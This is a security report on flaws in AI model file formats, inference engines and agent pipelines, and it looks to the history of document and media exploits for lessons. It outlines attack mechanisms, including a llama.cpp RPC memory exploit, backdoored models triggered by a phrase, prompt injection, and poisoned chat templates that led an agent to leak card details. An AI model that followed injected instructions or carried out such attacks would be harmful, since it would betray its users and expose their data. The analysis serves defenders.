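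These counts include only published flaws, so they depend on how hard people have looked. vLLM has the most, but it also has features the others lack, such as caches that several customers share. Both of its model-file flaws involved PyTorch's pickle loader, not safetensors. This fits the idea that a small, strict format like safetensors is easier to read safely, although two flaws are weak evidence.

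### Thirteen known flaws and seven new ones

The team also built a scanner, LIMAScan, which sends malformed files and requests to a running program and checks for crashes, error logs and leaked data. It uses 18 handmade files, 13 of them GGUF models with bad values in the header fields. Its 33 tests took about four minutes and triggered 13 flaws that were already public and seven that were not.

The paper describes the 13 flaws as still unpatched in the latest stable releases, which probably overstates the problem. Nine were in vLLM 0.8.3, which seems to date from April 2025, well before the tested versions of the other programs. Later releases of vLLM may have fixed them. The other four involved model files, three in LocalAI and one in Ollama. The study's dataset lists no model-file flaws for LocalAI, so the scanner was presumably triggering flaws there that researchers had first reported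 in another program. llama.cpp passed every test based on a known flaw.

The new flaws were as follows:

- In Ollama, a huge text length or list length in a GGUF file crashed the server (two flaws).
- In LocalAI, a GGUF file that claimed to have more than four billion metadata entries used up the memory.
- Also in LocalAI, a model's settings could make the server start any program, and a template in the settings could reveal secrets such as passwords for other services (two flaws).
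- In llama.cpp, a request containing thousands of nested brackets or objects in the rules for the model's output crashed the server (two flaws).

Three of the seven flaws were in code that parses model files, and all three caused crashes. The most serious of the seven, the LocalAI settings flaw, involved no parsing error. LocalAI lets a model's settings name programs that connect the model to outside tools, and it started those programs without checking them. This is built-in execution in a file that an administrator might take for a list of preferences.

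### The same fields in C++ and Go

llama.cpp is a C++ program, while Ollama and LocalAI are mostly in Go, a language that checks memory accesses as the program runs. Sen and colleagues found that the header fields that corrupt memory in llama.cpp also crash the Go programs.

In one Ollama flaw, the parser read a text's length as an unsigned 64-bit number and converted it to a signed one, so 2⁶³ became −2⁶³. The parser then checked only that the length was no greater than the size of its buffer, and the negative number passed, much as the negative count did in Adobe's BLEND instruction. In C++, the next step could have accessed memory outside the buffer. Go doesn't allow a slice with a negative length, so the 48-byte file that triggered the flaw made the program stop with an error.

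In 2024, an unchecked count of metadata entries caused a heap overflow in llama.cpp (CVE-2024-23605), which its developers fixed. LocalAI's memory problem came from the same missing check in a separate GGUF library, written in Go. The library tried to reserve memory for the full number of entries declared in the file, until the operating system killed the process.

Sen and colleagues correctly conclude that the choice of language changes the flaw's effects but doesn't remove the flaw, though this understates the benefit of using Go. A user whose chat program crashes can delete the file and restart, whereas one whose program runs an attacker's code may lose passwords or documents. A crash matters more on a server with many users, especially if the attacker can send the file again after each restart. These results seem to support memory-safe languages as a defence against the worst outcome.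 They also show that programs in these languages need size limits as much as C++ programs do, since Go's rules don't stop a program from using up all the memory.

*Bleeding Llama*, from trackr.live, describes CVE-2026-7482, a later flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.17.1 in May 2026. An attacker could upload a GGUF file that declared a tensor larger than the data it contained. When Ollama converted the weights to use fewer bits, it read past the end of its memory block and saved what it found in the new model file. The attacker could then make the server send out that file. The leaked memory might hold other users' questions, instructions for other models, or the keys to paid services.

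Go's checks would normally stop a read like that, but they don't cover C or C++ code that a Go program calls, just as Rust's checks didn't cover libwebp. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, place the Ollama flaw in the layer where programmers manage memory by hand, along with several flaws they found in llama.cpp. Their company, Cyera, also found the Ollama flaw. LIMAScan tested Ollama 0.17.0, the last version before the fix, but didn't report this leak. Its GGUF tests mainly looked for crashes, and an engine that reads too far may not crash.

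### Attacks that arrive as network messages

A malicious model file works only if somebody loads it. Inference engines also receive messages over networks, and a flaw in the code that handles those messages can give an attacker access. Switching to the safetensors file format doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't supply any model weights.

Engines usually send these messages because a model is too large for one graphics card or one machine. The engine divides the model among several processes, which exchange tasks and intermediate results. vLLM used pickle for this in every channel that Sen and colleagues examined. Anyone who could reach one of those channels could send a pickle that ran code on the server. All seven vLLM flaws in the study's second group worked this way.

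Pickle is as convenient for sending messages between processes as it is for saving models, and the developers probably assumed that only their own processes would connect. But one of vLLM's internal services accepted connections on all of a machine's network addresses, whatever the administrator had configured. Sen and colleagues recommend switching to formats that carry only data, such as MessagePack or Protocol Buffers, which would remove the whole group of flaws instead of protecting each channel separately.

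Add-ons can bring the problem back. In October 2026 The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported CVE-2026-105192, a then unpatched flaw in LMCache, an add-on for vLLM servers. An attacker could run code without logging in if the administrator had made LMCache's multiprocess server reachable from other machines. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialisation and lists versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as vulnerable, so 0.5.6 presumably fixed it.

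llama.cpp divides its work through an optional component called the RPC server, which lets one machine ask another to store tensors and calculate with them. The server doesn't ask clients for a password. On 26 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a memory flaw in this component. According to Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, the attack goes like this:

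1. The attacker connects and asks where the server keeps its blocks of memory. The server answers, because clients need this information for ordinary work.
2. The attacker asks it to copy one tensor over another and describes the destination as having no elements.
3. The server skips its bounds check for an empty destination but still makes the copy, to an address the attacker chose.

The server's answer in the first step also gets the attacker past address randomisation. The result can be a crash or running code.

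ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists builds from b11450 up to b12657 as affected, and the fix came out two days before the disclosure. CISA had not listed the flaw as known to be exploited, and Faisal knew of no attacks. Few people are exposed, because someone who runs llama.cpp on a single computer normally doesn't start the RPC server. The documentation calls the server "fragile and insecure" and tells users to keep it off open networks.

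An earlier flaw in the same component was also triggered by a zero: according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, the server skipped all its bounds checks if a message gave 0 as the tensor's buffer, so an attacker could read and write any of the process's memory. The developers fixed that case but left other fields in the message unchecked. In August, Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) described another flaw in the same function that the fix had therefore missed. The GitHub report of this second flaw had closed automatically after nobody responded.

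Tokarev and Itach published ten llama.cpp flaws in August 2026. They had begun reporting them in July 2025, and the project closed several of the reports without a fix. Five flaws were still open in June 2026, so they published their own patches. Some of the flaws concerned GGUF metadata, but the two most severe involved ordinary web requests. llama.cpp's web server has an option to unload the model after a quiet period. With the option on, a request that arrived at the wrong moment could keep using the model's vocabulary after the server had released the memory that held it. Tokarev and Itach got their own data into the released memory in about one of every 100 attempts, but stopped before using this to run code. Administrators can avoid both flaws by leaving the option off.

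One of the five unpatched flaws was in code that restores a saved conversation state. This state lets an engine resume a long conversation without reprocessing it, but it is another file the engine must parse. A team that carefully checks its models might not think to check these files too.

When a server accepts uploads, attackers can exploit flaws in its file parser over the network, just as they can exploit flaws in how it handles messages. Ollama's memory leak was in a file parser, and an attacker could upload a file and trigger the parsing without logging in. Downloading models only from trusted publishers does not prevent such an attack, so the administrator has to control who can connect to the server.

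### Can the weights alone cause a fault?

A model file can have a valid header and consistent sizes but malicious weights. The engine does little with weights except multiply and add, so a strange weight usually changes the answer but not where in memory the engine reads or writes. A few operations, however, use calculated or stored values to choose those locations.

The simplest case is a table lookup. Each token, a word or piece of a word, has a number, which the engine uses to find the token's row in a table. For the user's text, that number comes from the vocabulary, so the weights don't affect it. For text the model generates, the engine uses the weights to calculate a score for every possible token, chooses one token, and looks up its row for the next step. If there are 50,000 scores, numbered from 0, the chosen number is always between 0 and 49,999, whatever the scores are. It can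 fall outside the table only if the table has fewer rows than there are scores, a mismatch between two dimensions that a loader can check for in advance.

Expert routing works in much the same way. Some models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Weights called the router score the experts, and the engine runs those with the highest scores. Malicious weights could send every token to the same expert, but they can't select expert 500 in a model with 128.

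The most plausible way for weights alone to cause a memory error is probably through the floating-point value "not a number" (NaN), though this still requires a mistake in the engine. NaN is the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether it is greater or less than something is false. A search for the highest score might start with its answer set to −1, meaning "none yet". If all the scores were NaN, the answer would still be −1 at the end, and careless code might use it as a position, accessing memory before the start of the list. C++'s standard sorting function can also run past the end of a list if comparisons are inconsistent, as they can be with NaN. Weights can contain NaN, and the safetensors loader doesn't check for it.

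Some compressed formats replace each weight with a position in a quantisation table, a short list of preset values, so the stored weights directly determine which memory the engine reads. A four-bit position can take 16 values. If the table had only 12 entries, four of those values would make the engine read past the end. A designer can prevent this by giving the table an entry for every possible position.

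Sparse tensors are riskier. PyTorch can store a table that is mostly zeros as a list of the nonzero numbers and their positions. To expand the list, software writes each number to its stated position, so it must first check that every position is inside the table. These positions are similar to the stored addresses that made Dullien's linked-list program exploitable.

Sen and colleagues trace the parser flaws in their study to header fields, not to weight values. Tokarev and Itach likewise point to tensor shapes, counts and types. This is only modest evidence that weights are safe, because researchers have mostly tested headers. All 13 of LIMAScan's GGUF files had malformed header fields, so the scanner was very unlikely to find a flaw that depended on the weights.

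A model's weights can also affect other parsers through the text the model writes. To use a tool such as web search, a model writes a request in a set format, and vLLM has code that extracts these requests from the model's output. Two of the flaws the study covers allow certain text to keep that code running for an extremely long time. Sen and colleagues classify them as poorly checked requests. But because the code reads the model's output, someone could presumably train a model to write the harmful text and stall the server. This would delay other users but not corrupt memory.

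### No known attack on real users

The known attacks on people who download models used pickle, scripts in repositories or chat templates. Neither the LIMA study nor the advisories on these llama.cpp and Ollama flaws report a real attack that corrupted memory through a model file.

Attackers have had little reason to develop memory exploits for inference engines, because pickles are easier to use. A malicious pickle runs code reliably on any computer that loads it without restrictions, while a memory exploit usually has to match a particular version of the engine. The build number of llama.cpp rose by more than 4,500 between the LIMA tests and late November 2026, and an exploit for one build might fail on the next. However, many applications include a copy of llama.cpp and update it less often, which would keep an exploit working for longer.

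Some attempts may also have gone unnoticed. Model files are large, downloads sometimes fail, and new models often need a newer engine than the user has installed. Someone whose program crashed while loading a model would probably delete the file and download it again.

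## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict for models

Attackers were using each format below by the year given, and may have started earlier.

| Case | Format appeared | Abused by | Main route | What reduced the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office documents | Word macros, by the mid-1990s | 1995 | Built-in execution, plus some parser flaws | Removing the old Equation Editor (2018) and blocking macros from the internet (2022) |
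| PDF | 1993 | 2009 | Parser flaws, often with help from JavaScript | Sandboxes and patches |
| Fonts | 1984 | 2011 | Parser flaws in the interpreters for font programs | Moving font code out of the Windows kernel, filters, memory-safe rewrites |
| Images, audio and video | 1980s onwards | 2005 | Parser flaws, except in WMF | Separate processes, compiler checks, memory-safe decoders |
| Pickle and similar model files | 1990s | 2025 | Built-in execution | Restricted loading by default, and safetensors |
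| Safetensors and GGUF | 2022 and 2023 | 2026 (GGUF only) | Built-in execution through chat templates | Hugging Face disabled the known malicious models, but there is no general defence yet |
| Inference engines that read GGUF | 2023 | No known attack through a malformed file | Parser flaws | Size checks, added as researchers find flaws |

Attacks usually began once people routinely opened files from strangers, such as documents sent by email, fonts in web pages and models from sharing sites. A format's age is a poor guide to the timing. Fonts had contained programs for more than 25 years before Duqu, and Python programmers had used pickle for decades before malicious models appeared on Hugging Face. But people have downloaded GGUF files from strangers since the format began, which may be why attackers needed only three years.

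The table shows six patterns in the older cases, and each has a counterpart in model files. It can't show how likely a new format is to become dangerous, because it leaves out formats that never caused trouble.

### Convenience features become ways to run code

Macros, PDF scripts and pickle's ability to call functions all saved people work before attackers used them. A single feature can also provide both routes. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from PDF JavaScript. Attackers exploited a buffer overflow in Adobe's text-formatting function, and they ran code through the Foxit reader's function for opening web addresses.

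Among model files, the counterparts are chat templates, Python code in repositories and the LocalAI settings that could start any program. Sen and colleagues traced 12 of the 60 flaws they studied (20%) to software that passed untrusted input to something that runs code, such as pickle, a template engine or the command line.

But many convenient features do no harm. Safetensors files can carry notes, which no program runs, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through TensorFlow's graphs. A feature seems most dangerous when it can reach something outside the file, such as another program, a web address or a function chosen by name. Font programs can't do this, so attackers also needed an error in the interpreter. This suggests developers should look most closely at any new field in a model file that names code, an address or a tool.

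### Old and rarely used code holds serious flaws

The Equation Editor, the BLEND instruction and Apple's ADJUST instruction all fit this pattern. A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video, fits only part of it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an AI model made by their company, Anthropic, found the flaw in the decoder for H.264, one of the most popular video formats.

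H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. The entries are 16-bit numbers, all initially set to 65,535, meaning "no slice". But FFmpeg counts slices with a 32-bit number, so a frame with 65,536 slices has one numbered 65,535. At the edge of that slice, the decoder treats a nonexistent block as part of the same slice and writes outside its memory. The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues thought the vulnerability would be hard to exploit, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

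The code was old, but people used it constantly. The input was rare, since real frames have only a handful of slices. Old and obscure formats may therefore be dangerous mainly because so few of their possible inputs have ever reached the code, which can also be true of a popular format.

Most model software is too new to contain code left over from 20 years ago, and researchers have found many flaws in its current code. But its code can quickly become outdated while copies stay in use. The llama.cpp project published a sample showing how to run models in an Android app, and developers copied it into dozens of projects. Tokarev and Itach found that one part of such an app could release memory while another part was still using it. llama.cpp has since replaced the sample, but this only partly fixed the problem and left the existing copies unchanged.

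### Shared libraries spread one flaw to many products

The WebP flaw affected browsers, phones and chat programs because they all used libwebp. Many programs that run models similarly depend on llama.cpp. According to Tokarev and Itach, it is the engine behind Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects, including Android apps such as PocketPal AI.

A program can also inherit a flaw in a safeguard it relies on. vLLM's developers turned on PyTorch's restricted loading for model weights, but vLLM was still vulnerable because older versions of PyTorch had the flaw that let a malicious file bypass the restriction.

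Separate code doesn't solve the problem, however. Ollama's and LocalAI's own GGUF parsers failed on the same header fields as llama.cpp's, and each of the three needs its own fix. A shared library can be fixed once, but the fix still has to reach every product that has its own copy.

The delay between a fix and its release has become more dangerous. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses Nisimi's search for security fixes that are in a project's main code but missing from its released versions. Bressers says these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. An attacker who finds one can learn about the flaw from the fix while users still have the vulnerable version.

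### Warnings and scanners do less than safe defaults and removal

Word users clicked through warnings for decades, and programmers have ignored them too. vLLM's developers used pickle for internal messages despite the warning in Python's documentation. Scanners are also an imperfect defense, because attackers can test their files against them before uploading.

Unsafe defaults also contribute to many flaws. Sen and colleagues attribute 14 of their 60 flaws, or 23%, to missing access controls. Developers designed the programs for one person on one computer, so many components don't require a login by default. People then connected these programs to networks without changing the settings.

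Some evidence points the other way. ModelScan caught most of the malicious pickles in the PickleBall test. Safe defaults can fail, as when one line in a settings file bypassed Hugging Face's trust_remote_code option. Removing a feature helps only people who install updates, and attackers still send exploits for the deleted Equation Editor. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of these measures.

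Still, a safe default protects people who have never heard of the danger. Developers of model software could start by requiring a login on every network service.

### Attackers move when a route closes

Proofpoint's figures on Office macros are the best evidence for this pattern. Attackers began to use disk images and shortcuts before Microsoft's macro block took full effect.

Attackers don't necessarily wait for an old route to close before they try a new one. Whoever made the malicious GGUF models in the November 2026 campaign probably chose the format because people who run models at home use it, not because safetensors and PyTorch's safer default had closed off pickle. Many repositories still offered models only in pickle format.

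Closing a route can still reduce harm, because attackers' alternatives may work less well. A malicious pickle runs as soon as someone loads it, whereas Mir2k's models needed the user to copy a command from a chat and run it. As restricted loading spreads, attackers will probably turn first to settings files, scripts, chat templates and exposed servers, which are all easier to attack than an engine's memory.

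### Automatic processing removes the need for a click

Phones decode pictures and voice messages before their owners see them, and desktop search programs have opened malicious files while indexing a disk. Model files have no close equivalent, since no common mail or chat program loads a model to show a preview. Of the patterns these cases share, this one has the least support among models so far.

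Servers are the main exception. In April 2026 CERT/CC published a note about CVE-2026-5757, a flaw in how Ollama handles GGUF files. An attacker could exploit it by uploading a model, so nobody on the victim's side had to choose the file. CERT/CC advised administrators to restrict or disable uploads. It had notified Ollama in February but received no statement from the company.

Services that convert or scan models also parse strangers' files without anyone opening them. AI agents could make this more common if people give them tasks and let them choose which model files to find and load.

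### Objections to the comparison

Model formats may not follow the path of PDF and Word's format, because they are newer and some, such as safetensors, are far simpler. None of the 25 model-file flaws in the study by Sen and colleagues involved safetensors, although the study concentrated on GGUF. But simple formats can gain features. PDF had no JavaScript in 1993 but added it within a few years. The objection is convincing for a file of weights but not for the settings, template and custom code that a user downloads with it.

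Another objection is that few people load model files, and those who do choose them deliberately. Billions of people receive documents and pictures, while most users of AI send their questions to a company's servers. But many people who use a program built on llama.cpp may not know that it loads model files. Those who run their own models can also be valuable targets. Tokarev and Itach mention intelligence agencies, trading firms and defence contractors, which may be unable to send their data to an outside company. An attacker who wanted a particular firm's secrets wouldn't need millions of victims, and neither did the makers of FORCEDENTRY.

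Safetensors is the best argument against the comparison. Hugging Face introduced this restricted format within a few years of people starting to share models widely, whereas Microsoft took 27 years after Concept to block macros from the internet by default. Many popular repositories soon offered safetensors, but most projects that switched also kept their older PyTorch files, which leaves some users exposed.

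Attacks through pickle will therefore probably decline faster than attacks through macros did. The attacks that continue will probably make more use of the parts of a model that safetensors doesn't cover, as the flaw in the Transformers library and the poisoned GGUF templates already do.

### No grammar for good weights

The largest difference between a model and a picture is that software, and sometimes people, act on what the model produces. If the image decoder works correctly, a hostile image file can produce nothing worse than an unpleasant picture, but a hostile model can produce harmful instructions even when the inference engine runs it exactly as designed.

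A recogniser can check a model file's lengths, dimensions and positions, but these don't reveal how the model will behave. The 81-byte safetensors file described earlier has 16 bytes (128 bits) of weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible settings, and the loader accepts all of them. Training a backdoor into a large model also changes the numbers and leaves the file's structure intact. Sen and colleagues cite work showing that a model can behave safely in ordinary tests and cause harm only when its input contains a trigger. They also cite researchers who inserted bad behaviour by editing a model's weights directly, without large-scale retraining.

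A grammar could list the exact files that somebody has approved, since any finite list is a regular language. A list of fingerprints does this. Such a list can detect a substituted file, but someone must first decide which models are good.

Testing every input isn't possible either. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even with unlimited time, the tester would need a definition of a bad answer that goes beyond grammar, because a false answer can be grammatical.

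### Checking what a model writes

Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025), in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, propose checking a model's output instead of its weights. They concentrate on two features:

- Structured output means that a model answers in a set format, such as JSON, so that another program can use the answer.
- Tool use means that a model writes a request, such as a database query, and software carries it out.

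Structured output and tool calls both turn a model's text into input for other programs. Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, told von Hippel and Miyazono that about 21% of its customers' requests used structured output and 33% involved tools, with little overlap. Roughly half of the requests therefore used one or the other, though the figures cover only one company. The two researchers also surveyed five start-up founders, and they treat the results as anecdotal. Four of the founders used structured output, but only one had built a custom parser for it.

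They warn that developers usually write these parsers bit by bit, as customers ask for features, and run them beside the main application without a sandbox. An attacker could persuade a model to write malformed output that exploits a flaw in the parser. A good parser should therefore assume nothing about the model's text. It should also give a clear error message, so the application can send it back to the model and ask for a corrected answer.

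A grammar can also limit the output as the model writes it. Models write one token at a time, so software can track the position in the grammar and block any token the grammar doesn't allow there. This works even for nested formats such as JSON. Von Hippel and Miyazono credit Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf with pioneering the method.

However, the software that enforces the grammar is another parser. Sen and colleagues found three flaws in which an invalid pattern in a request crashed vLLM's structured-output code. In two other flaws, that code stored every pattern it prepared without limit, so an attacker could fill the server's memory or disk by sending new patterns.

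Von Hippel and Miyazono want rules about what a request to a tool may do, for example that a database tool never deletes data. Software could enforce such a rule by accepting only a safe subset of the query language. They suggest using a sandbox, such as a temporary copy of the database, when the rules are too hard to write.

These measures would have stopped some of the attacks on agents. In the shopping experiment with poisoned templates, a rule that allowed connections only to the shop's own website would have kept the customer's card details from reaching the researchers' server. But a backdoored model could still buy the wrong product from that shop, and the order would pass every check on its format.

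Von Hippel and Miyazono therefore go too far when they call securing AI systems "a uniquely LangSec problem". They describe the goals of current AI systems as generally unknowable and unmodifiable, and their remedies offer no way to find a backdoor in a model's weights. LangSec can limit the harm from a bad model by restricting the requests the model can send to other software, but it can't show that a permitted request is the right one.

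### Hostile text in an agent's input

Ordinary text can also misdirect a sound model. In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page or an email, and an agent that was only supposed to read the text follows the instruction. This is Poll's forwarding problem, but it is harder to fix because a language model reads instructions and data as one text, whereas a database can receive a customer's name separately from its commands. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the problem unsolvable and describes current models as far more gullible than people.

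A different approach is to track where text came from instead of judging its content. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small language for programming agents this way. They proved that untrusted data can't influence results that are supposed to depend only on trusted data, except perhaps by stopping the program from finishing. They wrote the proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check them, and the proofs describe the same program that calls the model.

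Even this guarantee wouldn't make a backdoored model safe, because the trigger might be a common phrase in the user's own message. The model could then misbehave without reading any untrusted data.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of four widely used agents. It found that established operating system security methods could reduce many of the weaknesses, but that some of the agents' abilities were insecure by design. An agent that can read any email and run any command resembles Office with its macros always on. Its owner can make it safer by removing one of those abilities, but the agent can then no longer do some of the work it was meant to do.

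### How AI finds parser flaws

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became good at finding the kind of flaw that has recurred throughout the history of file formats. They find these flaws by improving fuzzers and by reading code.

Guo and colleagues built PDFuzzer, which tests JavaScript in PDF readers with sequences of related commands. A language model turns the readers' manuals, which run to more than 700 pages for Adobe's reader alone, into a grammar for each function. Over 30% of the functions are undocumented, so the model also works out what those probably do. It then looks for functions that affect each other. For example, a script can remove a form field only if it has already added a field with the same name. A program called a constraint solver chooses values that satisfy these conditions.

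In two weeks of testing on three PDF readers, PDFuzzer found 31 previously unknown flaws, while no rival tool found more than six. Some leaked information, and others could let an attacker run code. By the time the paper appeared, the makers of the readers had confirmed or fixed 26 of the flaws and paid $2,450 in rewards. PDFuzzer uses grammars to write input that gets deep enough into the program to trigger flaws, whereas LangSec's supporters use them to reject bad input.

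Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the H.264 flaw by reading code. The researchers had the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, giving the top score to code such as parsers of data from the internet. Separate copies of the model then examined the files, ran the program to check for suspected flaws and wrote reports, which another copy reviewed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. FFmpeg 8.1 fixed three of them.

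Those runs left many of FFmpeg's flaws undiscovered. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that another AI agent had found 21. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, says it found seven more in August, including one that had been in the code for 19 years. Decades of fuzzing and expert review had evidently missed many flaws in one of the most thoroughly tested parsers.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

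In April Anthropic began using the model on important software through Project Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings by 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. In the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The ledger probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's work. VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings could rise to 94.2% while duplicates multiplied. This is largely because the rate, as Anthropic (2026) defines it, covers only findings that an outside security firm has reviewed, and counts duplicates and flaws that developers decline to fix as real. The figure therefore suggests that the model seldom reports a bug that doesn't exist, but not that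 most of its findings matter. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and is openly critical of Anthropic, but others also describe a shortage of people to check and fix what AI finds. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The llama.cpp project struggled with just the ten flaws that Tokarev and Itach reported.

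### What this changes for attackers and defenders

Attackers benefit from AI that can write exploits as well as find flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave two Anthropic models a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The older model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and the newer one, Mythos Preview, did so 181 times. In a test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets.

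This weakens one reason for the lack of memory attacks through model files, which is that an exploit must match a particular build of the engine. That requirement becomes a much smaller obstacle if an AI system can adapt an exploit to each build with little effort. Pickles and poisoned templates would still be easier to use, so memory attacks may appear first against well-protected organisations that have blocked these easier methods.

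Attackers can also use AI to study fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If they can, keeping the details secret until a release is ready protects users less. Applications that include an old copy of llama.cpp would be especially exposed, because anyone can see what changed in the newer code.

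So far, known attacks have not kept pace with the discovery of flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442 CVEs whose discovery it traced to Anthropic. Many of those flaws are recent, and attackers may have used others without anyone noticing, so it is too early to take much reassurance from the low number.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers after a difficult transition, because developers will be able to find flaws before releasing their code. Fuzzing followed that course, which supports the prediction, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. The prediction is most plausible for software whose developers can publish fixes quickly and whose users receive them automatically. Phone decoders and models' inference engines often fail one of these conditions.

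Easier discovery of flaws is also a reason to prefer small formats. The few hundred lines of safetensors code are short enough to search thoroughly or verify with a mathematical proof, and Rust already prevents most memory errors in them. A PDF reader contains so many parsers that new flaws may keep appearing for years, and each new feature adds more code to search. Developers of GGUF loaders would probably gain more from strictly limiting every size in the file than from waiting for AI to report each missing check.

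Bug-finding AI helps least with built-in execution, because a pickle that calls a function or a template that adds an instruction is doing what its format allows. Developers have to decide which of these features to restrict and which old models they are willing to break, and better search tools don't settle that.
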